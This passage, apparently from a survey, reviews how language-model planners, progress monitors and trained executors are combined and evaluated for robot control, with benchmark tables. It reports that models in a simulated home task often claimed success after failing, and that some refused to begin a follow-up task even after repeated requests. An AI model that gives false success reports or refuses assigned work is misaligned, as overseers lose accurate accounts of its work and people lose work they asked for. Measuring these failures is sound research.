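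Two tasks account for 82 of the three-tier system's 167 failures. In StopCube, the robot must press a button when a moving cube reaches a target, for instance on its second pass. In InsertPeg, it must fit a peg into a box. The system succeeded in only 9 of 50 episodes of each task. Most of the failed InsertPeg episodes ran out of time, but none of the failed StopCube episodes did. The executor is a plausible cause, since it completes only 16% of InsertPeg episodes even with correct instructions from the simulator, but Chen and colleagues haven't traced the failures to a module.

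They also tested only the complete system. Replacing the monitor with calls at fixed intervals would show what the monitor contributes, and similar tests could remove the history or use a smaller planner. They ran no such tests, so the 79.13% might be due more to GPT-6 Astra's ability to read the history than to the choice of trigger. The prompts and some of the triggers were specific to each task, so a new task would need new ones.

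### When "finished" is wrong

In Hu and colleagues' simulations, a monitor did more harm by falsely reporting success than by missing real successes. A false report also leaves a record of an event that never happened, which can mislead the planner in later calls.

Suppose the robot must put a cube on a target three times and then press a button. On the second attempt, the cube lands beside the target, but the monitor reports success. The record now reads:

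```
pick up the cube for the first time     completed
place the cube on the target            completed
pick up the cube for the second time    completed
place the cube on the target            completed  (false)
```

The planner outputs one more pick, one more placement, and then a button press. The robot follows every instruction but fails the task because it has made only two placements.

In the three-tier system, GPT-6 Astra would have little chance of catching this. It has no memory between calls, and for this task it receives the text record but no images of earlier attempts. Its prompt describes the record's entries as "confirmed past actions". The current image might show the cube beside the target, but that evidence disappears once the robot picks the cube up again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a false completion corrupts the record but didn't measure how often this happens.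 As a safeguard in one task, they require GPT-6 Astra to confirm from the images that the robot has pressed the second of two buttons.

Other researchers have measured how accurately their monitors detect finished subtasks. Across 23,145 checks in *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, 88.6% of the monitor's "finished" reports were correct (precision), and the monitor recognised that a subtask was finished in 61.8% of the checks on finished subtasks (recall). The monitor that Ji and colleagues used had a precision of about 82% and a recall of about 35%.

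Even a precision of 88.6% is low for a long task. If errors are independent, ten "finished" reports are all correct only 30% of the time (0.886¹⁰). The lower recall is less worrying because the monitor can detect a missed completion at the next check. With a recall of 61.8%, three independent checks would all miss a finished subtask about 6% of the time (0.382³). Real checks aren't independent, though, and the delays add up. In one part of the *LADDER* tests, 4.4% of subgoals were never started because the robot was still working on finished ones.

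Making a monitor more cautious also adds delay. The monitor in *RMBench* (2026) needs eight positive signals before it moves on. More context can improve both precision and recall. When Ji and colleagues gave their monitor eight recent images instead of one, precision rose from about 76% to 82% and recall from 22% to 35%. They still call the planner at a fixed interval as a fallback.

A later skill sometimes exposes a monitor's mistake. *MobiAgent* (2026) describes a robot that stopped slightly short of a trash can, but its monitor wrongly accepted the position. The robot then tried to grasp the can until it ran out of retries, though the failed grasps could eventually trigger a new plan. In a counting task that requires three placements before a button press, the later skill doesn't expose a missed placement, because the button works just as well after two.

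A record kept by a language model can also go wrong when the monitor makes no error. Jiang and colleagues compared a note that GPT-6 Astra rewrote at every decision with a log kept by ordinary software. The log lists each command and the gripper's opening and height afterwards, and the planner can also reread all its earlier notes. With a motion planner as the executor, both versions succeeded in about 92% of 256 episodes. Excluding episodes where the motion planner found no path, the rewritten note led to 12 failures and the log to 4. In several of the 12, the model left a placement out of its next note and the robot made one too many. The log preserves the number of placements, though it doesn't show whether the gripper held the right cube.

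### Checking the record before each skill

An accurate record goes out of date when objects move. In *ADM-Planner*, a wheeled robot collects drink containers while a drone looks for more. Each container has one entry with its position, status, and the confidence, time and source of the latest sighting. Unsupported sightings lose weight over time, falling to 37% of their original weight after 18 steps in the main simulation.

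The language model can write a plan of several skills, but the robot commits to only one at a time. Before each skill, a program checks it against the latest entries, for example to confirm that a can is still available. Let C be the facts that have just changed and D the facts that the rest of the plan depends on. The system asks for a new plan when a skill fails or when

C ∩ D ≠ ∅

which means that at least one changed fact matters to the plan. If someone moves the can that the robot is driving towards, the system replans. If the drone corrects the position of a can that isn't in the plan, the robot carries on.

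The largest test had many false or late sightings and 14 containers, some of which moved. Each version had 100 runs. Prompt size is in arbitrary units.

| Record available to the planner | Success | Prompt size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 5,978 |
| Initial map only | 62% | 3,876 |
| Every observation | 97% | 53,049 |
| Current entries, filtered for relevance | 100% | 2,212 |

Updating the record made the biggest difference. The filter mainly reduced the amount of text, since the gap between 97% and 100% could be due to chance. These runs used a simple rule instead of a language model to choose the next container.

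With GPT-5 Mini as the planner, both updated versions completed all three of their runs, and the filter reduced the average number of calls from 7 to 6. In a simulator with realistic physics, the success rate over 20 runs was 50% with the initial map and 100% with each updated version. The real robot delivered all five containers in every layout tested, although it knew about only one container at the start. None of these tests removed the check before each skill, so its own contribution is unknown.

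A weakness of the design is that once the system has verified a delivery, a new sighting of the container can't change the record. This protects the record from camera errors, but if the verification was wrong, the container stays marked as delivered while it lies on the ground.

### What moves while the planner thinks

Chen and colleagues paused the simulator whenever GPT-6 Astra was planning. In early runs without the pause, the executor used up all 1,300 steps in most episodes before the planner answered.

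In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose every hand position in RoboMME, again with the simulator paused. The model succeeded in 92.1% of episodes, and its calls took 18.3 seconds on average. RoboMME runs at 20 steps per simulated second, so a call of that length would use 366 steps if the simulator kept running in real time. At that rate, the three-tier system's average of 3.63 calls would take about 1,330 steps, more than the whole step budget.

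In StopCube, the three-tier system's monitor alerts the planner only 16 to 32 steps (0.8 to 1.6 seconds) before the cube reaches the target, so the system would have no chance at the task without the pause.

For a moving object, the distance travelled during a call is its speed times the delay. If a mug moves along a conveyor belt at 5 cm per second, then during an average call it travels

0.05 m/s × 18.3 s = 0.915 m

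A robot that reached for the mug's position in the original image would miss by more than 90 cm. To keep the error below 1 cm, the planner would have to answer within 0.2 seconds.

Aiming ahead of the mug works only if the delay is predictable. In Jedlicki and colleagues' run, the model's median response time was 14 seconds, but one call in twenty took 45 seconds or longer. In those extra 31 seconds, the belt moves 1.55 m. A safer approach is for the planner to specify which mug to pick up and the executor to find its current position from new images.

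Tests that pause the simulator while the model decides overstate what a robot can do in a changing world. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with moving scenes when the simulator paused, but 17 in real time. The effect on safety can be much larger. In *RT-Safe* (2026), agents navigating among pedestrians and vehicles reached the goal about as often in both modes, but the share of runs completed without a safety incident fell from 19.8% with pauses to 0.7% without. A typical message to the model was "While you were deciding, you collided with a pedestrian." The prompts also differed, with the real-time version recommending shorter actions, so the delay may not explain the entire drop.

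The robot's behaviour while it waits for the model also matters. An arm at a table can usually hold still, but stopping in front of a moving vehicle is dangerous. Continuing the last command can also be dangerous. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) gives a video game example, in which Mario keeps running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng et al. (2025) instead have the agent carry out a stored plan immediately while a second process reviews it and sends corrections. They also account for thinking time by advancing their simulator by the number of frames that would have passed.

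The survey recommends reporting how old the observation behind each action is when the action takes effect, counting from when the camera captured it. In the three-tier system without pauses, the executor's images would be about a second old by the end of a chunk, while the planner's instruction would be based on an image from about 18 seconds earlier. Many of those instructions contain a pixel coordinate, which could send the executor to a place a moving object had already left.

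## Working out which module failed

If a robot was supposed to put a mug on the shelf and the mug is on the floor, that alone doesn't show which module failed. The planner may have chosen a bad spot, the executor may have lost its grip, or the monitor may have reported success too early. Researchers often read the logs of failed runs and label each failure, which is how Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of SayCan's errors to its language model. But a log can fit more than one explanation. Researchers can get firmer evidence by replacing one module with an oracle, a stand-in with privileged information, and measuring how often the robot then succeeds.

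### The substitution test

| Planner | Executor | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | The complete system |
| Real | Oracle | The planner, with the information it receives |
| Oracle | Real | The executor, with this kind of instruction |
| Oracle | Oracle | Whether the skill library is sufficient for the task at all |

An oracle executor is usually a simulator routine that has the position of every object and carries out any valid skill without error. An oracle planner can be a list of correct steps stored with the task, or a human expert, as in the test of Hi Robot. If the robot still fails with both oracles, the fault lies in the skills or the test.

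A simulator can replay a failed episode with a single module replaced. One replay is weak evidence, because a language model may answer differently the second time. Jedlicki and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra twice on the same episodes, adding one sentence about left and right to the prompt for the second run. On the 15 tasks that the sentence wasn't meant to fix, 37 of 750 episodes ended differently in the two runs.

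### RoboMME with one module replaced

Dai and colleagues made both substitutions on RoboMME, their set of 16 simulated memory tasks. To test planners, they turned each task into a series of choices. A person or a model watches a clip of what has just happened, picks an action from a list, and clicks on a point in the image. If the action is to pick up a cube, a program with access to the simulator picks up the cube nearest the click, and it always succeeds. They call this program an "oracle planner" because it plans the arm's motion, but it replaces the executor.

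In October 2026, Jedlicki and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-6 Astra. To check their set-up, they also retested GPT-4o, which scored 30.8%, close to its original score.

| Who chose the actions | Success over 800 episodes |
|---|---|
| People (18 participants) | 90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 27.9% |

The people mostly failed because they forgot things. They lost count of their actions or forgot part of a path they had watched earlier.

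For the opposite test, Dai and colleagues kept a learned executor, π0.5 trained on RoboMME, and gave it the correct next step from the simulator. It succeeded 84.1% of the time when each instruction included the target's position in the image, but 49.6% when the instruction was in words alone. The difference was largest when containers had covered the cubes and then swapped places (99% compared with 16%). The executor has no memory of the swap, so without a position it can't tell which container to lift.

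Comparing the test results can show which module is at fault in a particular task. In InsertPeg, the peg-fitting task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94% of the time with the oracle executor. The three-tier system, which also plans with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded only 18% of the time, close to the 16% that the learned executor achieved when given correct instructions. The executor is therefore very likely responsible for most of that system's failures. The results for StopCube, the task with the moving cube, are less clear, because each module scored about 50% when the other was an oracle.

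### Why the two scores can't be multiplied

Multiplying the planner's score by the executor's score gives a wrong prediction of the complete system's success for both RoboMME systems on which this can be tested. The prediction is too high for one and too low for the other.

| Planner | Planner's score | Executor's score | Product | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.9% | 84.1% | 40% | 11.6% |
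| GPT-6 Astra (three-tier system) | 77.8% | 84.1% | 65% | 79.1% |

One problem is that averages hide which tasks each module finds difficult. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and each module always succeeds at one and always fails at the other. Both modules average 50%, so the product is 25%. The complete system would actually succeed half the time if both modules fail at the same task, and never if they fail at different ones. Multiplying within each task t and then averaging avoids this:

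(1/16) · Σ pₜ · eₜ

Here pₜ is the planner's success rate on the task and eₜ is the executor's. For GPT-6 Astra this gives 66%, almost the same as the simple product, so the mix of tasks doesn't explain the gap.

The bigger problem is that the planner worked under different conditions in the two settings. In the oracle test, GPT-6 Astra received one image for every 1.5 seconds of action and RoboMME's own prompts. For the three-tier system, Chen and colleagues wrote new prompts and, for some tasks, supplied far more images. In PickHighlight, which requires remembering which cubes lit up, the model scored 28% in the oracle test with a flawless executor and 84% in the three-tier system with an imperfect one, so 28% cannot be a fixed property of the planner.

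For Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, switching from the oracle executor to the learned one made the conditions harder. The oracle executor corrects a slightly misplaced click by choosing the nearest suitable object, and it finishes every action it starts. With the learned executor, Gemini had to write positions that would be used as given and decide when to move on to the next step. It also received the current image and a list of earlier steps instead of a clip of what had just happened. Positions had greatly helped when they came from the simulator, but Gemini did better without them (23.3%) than with them (11.6%), so a more precise instruction helps only if the planner can get the details right.

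A complete system also has to handle mistakes that neither test includes. An oracle executor never drops a cube, so the planner doesn't have to recover from a drop, and an oracle planner never selects the wrong cube.

### The gripper that stayed closed

GPT-6 Astra's 28% on PickHighlight came from one incorrect sentence in RoboMME's prompt. In this task, the robot presses a button, some cubes light up briefly, and the robot must then pick up all of those cubes. The prompt stated that the gripper reopens after a button press, but the oracle's button-pressing skill leaves it closed.

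The model therefore kept pressing the button when it should have moved on to the cubes. This was a reasonable response to the prompt, since a closed gripper would suggest the press hadn't finished. The model succeeded in only 14 of 50 episodes.

Jedlicki and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that the skill ends with the gripper closed. They first tried it on ten separate practice episodes, where successes rose from 2 to 10. They then reran the 50 test episodes, and the model succeeded in all 50. The model, the images and the skill were unchanged.

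A substitution test would attribute the original 36 failures to the planner, because the executor was an oracle and did exactly what the planner asked. The log would seem to confirm this, since it would show the planner pressing the same button repeatedly. But replacing the executor can't separate a planner's own mistakes from mistakes in the information it received.

The error seems to have affected the weaker models less. GPT-4o succeeded in 20 of the 50 episodes with the original prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% on this task in the earlier evaluation. GPT-6 Astra may have done worst because it followed the description most closely, though nobody has tested this.

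### Missing images and leaked answers

Five other tasks depend on brief events, such as two containers swapping places, which are easy to miss with one image every 1.5 seconds. When Jedlicki and colleagues supplied ten times as many images, GPT-6 Astra's successes on these tasks rose from 159 to 239 out of 250.

This change and the gripper note raised the model's overall score from 77.8% to 92.3%, reducing its failures from 178 of the 800 episodes to 62. About two thirds of the apparent planning failures therefore came from what the model had been shown or told.

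Some of this gain could be misleading if the corrections gave away the answers. To check, the researchers made the same corrections for GPT-4o on the same 300 episodes.

| Model | Successes before | Successes after | Episodes gained | Episodes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 173 | 289 | 119 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 61 | 26 | 17 |

GPT-4o's overall score rose only from 30.8% to 31.9%, which could be due to chance. The corrections seem to have supplied information that only the stronger model could use, rather than the answers themselves, which should have helped both models. However, the researchers chose the corrections by studying GPT-6 Astra's failures and tried the extra images directly on the test episodes, so the 92.3% score may be slightly inflated.

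The researchers rejected a third correction because it let the model rely on timing revealed by the oracle. In StopCube, the oracle's waiting skill stops advancing time 1.5 seconds before the cube must stop, which is exactly when the robot should start to press the button. The researchers added to the prompt that pressing takes about 1.5 seconds and that the model should press when waiting has no further effect. Successes rose from 24 to 43 out of 50, but the model no longer needed to judge the cube's movement. The researchers treat the overall score with this correction, 94.6%, as a diagnostic result only.

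Missing information in a prompt can do as much damage as wrong information. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot's hand directly to swing a cube between a left and a right target. The front camera faces the robot, so left and right are reversed in its image. The model failed all 50 episodes when the prompt didn't explain whose left and right the instructions meant. After the researchers added a sentence explaining this, it succeeded in all 50.

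### Errors at the boundary

Neither module caused the gripper error, since the planner followed the description it was given and the skill worked as programmed. Such errors arise where one module passes information to another.

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent skill or object | The planner calls `wash(mug)`, but the library has no such skill | Compare every call with the library before running it |
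| Wrong description | The gripper stays closed when the prompt says it will open | Run each skill alone and compare the result with its description |
| Missing or false success report | The record says the mug is on the shelf, but it is on the floor | Check the report against the simulator or a fresh image |
| Text taken as a command | The robot moves though nobody asked it to | Accept commands only through a separate channel |

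**Nonexistent skills** are the easiest to catch, and their frequency varies with the model and the setting. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 18 language models in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. In VirtualHome, 17% of Claude 3 Opus's plans included an invented action or object, compared with 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither model invented any in BEHAVIOR.

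More recent models still make such errors. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) classifies the failures of robot planners that can call tools. Invalid calls and wrong tool choices were fairly uncommon overall, but in one set of household tasks the rates reached 17.0% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 20.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A valid call can also mislead the planner. In object-handling tasks, bias caused by the tools accounted for up to 56.5% of failures for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

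**False success reports** can come from the planner as well as from a monitor. In *From Language to Action* (March 2026), Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues had language models run a simulated robot with an arm in a two-room home. The models called tools such as Move-To, Grab and Place, and each tool reported whether it had worked. Execution was almost as easy as with an oracle, because objects attached to the arm when it came close enough and the simulator supplied the names and locations of nearby objects.

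The robot first had to put a mug, a box and a cube on the shelves of a cupboard. If it succeeded, it then had to swap the mug and the cube, which meant temporarily putting one of them somewhere else.

| Model | Putting objects away | Swapping two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% of 18 runs | 100% of 16 runs |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% of 311 | 75.5% of 306 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% of 400 | 66.2% of 320 |
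| GPT-4.1 | 100% of 84 | 44.4% of 81 |

At the end of each task, the model wrote a report stating whether it had succeeded, and the researchers checked this against the simulator. Every model that failed at least once reported success after some of its failures. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success every time, so about 75 of its reports on the swapping task were false. Evidently, a model could receive accurate feedback on each action and still misjudge the whole task.

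Some models refused to start the second task because they treated it as already done. If a model still refused after ten requests, Shaji and colleagues counted the run as a failure. A log would show an idle robot, although nothing was wrong with its movements.

The models could also search their reports from earlier runs, so a false report could mislead a later attempt. Memory generally reduced the number of tool calls, but Qwen3 Coder did slightly worse at swapping as its memory grew. The researchers suspect that failures labelled as successes were the cause. They recommend having a person or a separate model check each report before the system stores it.

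These results are less general than the hundreds of runs suggest, because the objects and the robot started in the same places every time. The runs show how much a model's behaviour varies in one situation. The researchers also used compressed versions of Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek V3.1, which may have lowered those models' scores. All four models date from 2025.

Huang, Li and colleagues found in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (November 2026) that four commercially available robots sometimes moved when nobody had requested an action, partly because their software treated ordinary text as a command.

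### Errors inside the planner

A planner has several jobs, and the substitution test can separate these too. Li and colleagues gave the language model one job at a time and used existing data or ordinary software for the rest:

- **Interpreting the goal:** the model turns a request into a list of conditions that must hold at the end.
- **Choosing subgoals:** the model lists the intermediate states, and a search program finds actions that lead from one to the next.
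- **Choosing actions:** the model receives the correct goal and writes the full list of actions.
- **Describing actions:** the model writes each action's preconditions and effects, and a classical planner tries to solve the task with them.

The 100 tasks in BEHAVIOR take an average of 14.6 steps. The table shows how four models did when they had to choose the actions.

| Model | Reached the goal | Left out a necessary step | Put steps in the wrong order |
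|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 36% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34% | 38% | 15% |

The most common error was to leave out a step, such as opening a box before taking something out of it. A precondition test would catch most of these errors. o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, made far fewer of them. It was the newest model in the study, so the figures for the other three are weak evidence about planners in late 2026.

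Errors in interpreting the goal were less obvious. When the task was to drink water, GPT-4o listed an open freezer as part of the goal, although opening the freezer was only a step towards it. A planner that followed this goal literally would leave the freezer open. When the task was to serve a meal, every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate, probably because people say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate. Even a perfect executor would then put the chicken directly on the table.

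Models also made systematic errors when describing actions. They tended to leave out preconditions about an object's state and to add effects the action wouldn't have. A classical planner that relies on such a description may return a plan that fails in the simulator.

Other benchmarks divide planning errors differently, so their percentages are hard to compare. *EmbodiedBench* (2025), a test for vision-language models, has the model describe what it sees, reflect on it, and then write a plan. Errors at these stages count as perception, reasoning, and planning errors, respectively. *Robobench* (2025) attributes 45% of planning failures to "execution errors", but these are missing or incorrect steps in the plan rather than faults in the executor. Another 25% broke physical or common-sense constraints, 24% involved the wrong object or argument, and 6% were in the wrong format.

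### A robot with almost nothing to execute

Oracle executors exist mainly in simulators, which leave out much of the mess of a real building. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a real robot so simple that it hardly needs an executor. The robot is a wheeled base with cameras and a laser scanner but no arm. Standard software handles mapping and obstacle avoidance, while the language model chooses actions such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message.

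The job is to deliver butter to someone in an office. The researchers tested the whole delivery and five parts of it separately, giving each model five attempts at every task. Three people did the same tasks by remote control with the same tools.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
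| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 differed by only one success, with 30 attempts per model. Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 (27%), Grok 4 (23%) and Llama 4 Maverick (7%) did worse. Google had trained Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 specifically to reason about the physical world, but it scored lower than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores date from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

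Sharrock and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and found five kinds of failure: using tools badly, misreading the map, missing social cues, misinterpreting images and controlling small movements poorly. No single kind explained most of the results. In the waiting task, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later. Every action had worked, but the model hadn't waited for confirmation that the person had taken the butter.

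The success rates could understate or overstate a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.1 picked out the right bag as the likely one to hold the butter, but it got lost while moving in for a closer look and scored zero on that task. Its 60% on the long route seems to have been mostly luck. The models repeatedly chose points in a straight line towards the target without accounting for the walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted around the corner.

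Even this robot didn't fully separate planning from movement, because the model still had to choose distances and angles. During testing, one model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning to the researchers, but it misjudged the movement and the robot went over the edge.

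## Whether a separate executor is still needed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The picture came out well after five attempts. GPT-6 Astra looked at camera images and wrote where the gripper should go next, without a specialised robot model to carry out its instructions.

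Language models had controlled robots this directly before, but with more help. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), an early test of GPT-6 Astra, cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 wrote complete paths for a robot's hand but relied on other networks to find the objects.

### Setting every waypoint

Researchers have tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboMME with and without a trained executor. The three-tier system, in which the model plans for a version of π0.5, succeeded in 79.1% of the 800 episodes. When Jedlicki and colleagues had the model set every waypoint itself, it succeeded in 92.1%.

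For each waypoint, the model outputs a position and orientation for the hand and a command for the gripper. It receives one front-camera image for every 0.15 seconds of action and a current image from the wrist camera, but no depth measurements or object positions. Earlier images and the model's answers stay in the conversation.

Two tasks account for 55 of the 104 additional successes behind the 13-point gap. The direct version, using GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 46 of 50 InsertPeg episodes and 27 of 50 StopCube episodes, while the three-tier system succeeded in 9 of each. On InsertPeg, the direct version gained mainly by avoiding the three-tier system's weak executor, so the gap doesn't show that trained executors are a bad idea in general.

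The two systems also differ in their prompts, how much of the episode the model receives, and whether any part was trained on RoboMME. Jedlicki and colleagues ran their system once and made some design choices after trying it on the test episodes. Its score is slightly above the 90.5% that people achieved, but the people had an oracle executor.

An episode took an average of 9.5 calls to the model at 18.3 seconds each, so the simulator was paused for almost three minutes in total. Each episode cost about $0.39 at the prices the researchers assumed.

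They also read through the records of all 63 failures and gave each one a single label.

| What went wrong | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The model declared the task finished too early | 25 |
| The gripper touched a button by accident | 12 |
| The robot pressed a button too late | 11 |
| The motion planner found no path | 5 |
| The target was beyond the arm's reach | 4 |
| The software couldn't read the model's answer | 3 |
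| Other handling errors | 3 |

All but two of the early finishes came from MoveCube, a task in which the robot must move a cube the way a video has shown. The model solved all 21 episodes that required picking up the cube, but only 6 of the 29 that required pushing it. In the failures, it had correctly described the kind of push in the video but stopped with the gripper closed, and RoboMME counts a push as complete only if the gripper is open at the end. These failures have more to do with this unstated condition than with control of the arm.

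The accidental touches are control errors. In StopCube, the model tried to wait just above the button, but the height it chose, 3.2 to 4.0 cm, was low enough for the fingertips to press it. A tested skill for hovering over a button would probably have prevented this. In the four out-of-reach cases, the model tried to set a container down too far away, and the software moving the arm never reported that the target was out of reach. The arm stopped a few centimetres short and the episode ran out of time.

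The phrase "no executor" can mislead, because GPT-6 Astra chose a handful of hand poses per episode and a motion planner worked out the joint angles and the path between them. The model specified more of the movement than it would in a system built on `pick(mug)`, but it still relied on separate software to turn its choices into motion.

### How far down the model can go

Performance drops when the model has to control more of the movement. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compares ways of giving commands on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 18.1% of the time with commands that named a direction and a distance, 15.6% with hand poses, and 9.7% with joint angles.

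Controlling individual fingers is harder still. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had the model command all 22 joints of a simulated hand to keep a cylinder turning at a set speed. A small network trained for the task by reinforcement learning kept the cylinder close to its target angle 77% of the time, compared with 0.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The model never dropped a rectangular block but turned it too slowly. Rotating something in the hand requires some fingers to let go while others hold on, and the model tended to keep its existing grip.

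The model did no better at walking, where it had to write 1,625 numbers for each half second of movement and a trained controller then tried to follow them. It never reached the goal in five attempts at one obstacle course. On the last attempt, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls averaging almost 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours of computation. But when GPT-6 Astra only had to choose walking speeds or a few body targets for trained controllers, it beat the best published scores of three reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks.

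A model can also write the executor. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that sent target positions to a real robot 30 times a second and enforced safety stops. The researchers then froze the program, and the model controlled the robot's arms through it. The robot still had an executor, but it was neither written by a person nor trained on robot data.

### Twelve benchmarks and eight real robots

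*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tests the upper limit of direct control by relaxing two restrictions. Before a test, the model could study the benchmark's training demonstrations and write notes, example movements and helper programs for its own use. During the test, it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

Under these conditions the model succeeded in 81.9% of RoboDojo episodes and more than 95% of episodes in the LIBERO family of tabletop tasks. On RoboDojo the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, because the model could often detect a failed grasp and try again. The extra steps helped much less with long navigation tasks, where it lost track of its plan. The demonstrations helped most when they closely resembled the test. On four humanoid tasks they raised success from 70.8% to 90.8% with the usual number of steps.

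RoboDojo scores for the same model vary widely. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why by changing one part of the surrounding software at a time. The official version scored 29.7 out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Keeping every image from the episode and stopping each movement after at most 0.8 seconds for a new look raised the score to 38.0. The final version scored 50.3. It added the robot's own grip readings, depth estimates computed from the ordinary camera images, and code for working out 3D positions, and it removed the cap on the number of decisions. Over a set of 42 episodes, the gripper closed on nothing 41 times before the depth estimates were added and 16 times after, so some failures that looked like poor control were due to poor information.

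The twelve-benchmark study allowed demonstrations and extra attempts. With real robots, new tasks rarely come with demonstrations, and extra attempts take time and can break things. The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on eight robots without demonstrations, usually with an hour per trial.

| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one of the arms) | 2 of 4 |
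| Finding things with one of the mobile robots | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

On a humanoid robot, the model spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt to move an object took over an hour. Both of another robot's attempts to collect flowers ended because its torso overheated.

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Without a demonstration, a two-armed robot placed a block in all five trials but completed only 5 of 20 trials on four harder tasks. It never picked up a mango, which fit in the gripper only when approached from the right angle. One demonstration of a similar task raised the total from 10 of 25 to 20 of 25.

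The simulated test LIBERO-GeoMotion combines easy instructions with awkward movements, such as turning a long bar to fit through a gap. Of its 36 versions, GPT-6 Astra solved 4 without demonstrations and half with them. This is the clearest result against having the model control the robot directly, because it hardly had to work out what the task was. The model often took a reasonable next step that made a later one impossible, much like the step-by-step planners that Text2Motion was designed to improve on.

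### Adding a trained executor back

If GPT-6 Astra understands tasks well but moves clumsily, an obvious remedy is to pair it with a VLA. The twelve-benchmark study tested several ways of doing this on RoboDojo, using a version of π0.5 trained for that benchmark and staying within the usual number of steps.

| Arrangement | Success | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
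| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews each movement π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews four movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, with demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews movements, with demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

The third row, the standard planner and executor design, did worst. A plan helps little when the executor usually fails, and here the planner couldn't correct the movements. Success rose when GPT-6 Astra could accept, change or reject each proposed hand movement before the robot made it. Both models then share control of the movements, so this arrangement doesn't divide neatly into a planner and an executor.

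The Galbot team used a similar review system. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra either set waypoints or temporarily hand control to a trained network. One of these networks, InternW0-Δ, is a world action model, which resembles a VLA but also predicts future images. EBench has 26 simulated tasks for a two-armed mobile robot.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra alone | Trained network alone | Both |
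|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Dexterous hands, ten tasks (score out of 100) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |
| EBench with π0.5 | 46.7% | 41.4% | 53.0% |
| EBench with InternW0-Δ | 46.7% | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| RoboCasa kitchen tasks, all | 33% | 23% | 39% |
| RoboCasa, new combinations of skills | 56% | 4% | 36% |
| RoboLab, mostly simple pick-and-place | 98% | 36% | 92% |

The trained network helped most where it had been trained on the task and the movement was difficult, as with folding clothes or using dexterous hands. On RoboDojo, π0.5 supplied 86% of the movement steps and GPT-6 Astra supplied the rest. In the last two rows, the network had not been trained on the test tasks, and adding it lowered the score. The RoboLab difference is only three trials out of 50 and could be due to chance, as could the overall difference on RoboCasa. The drop from 14 to 9 successes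 out of 25 on new combinations is larger, but the sample is small.

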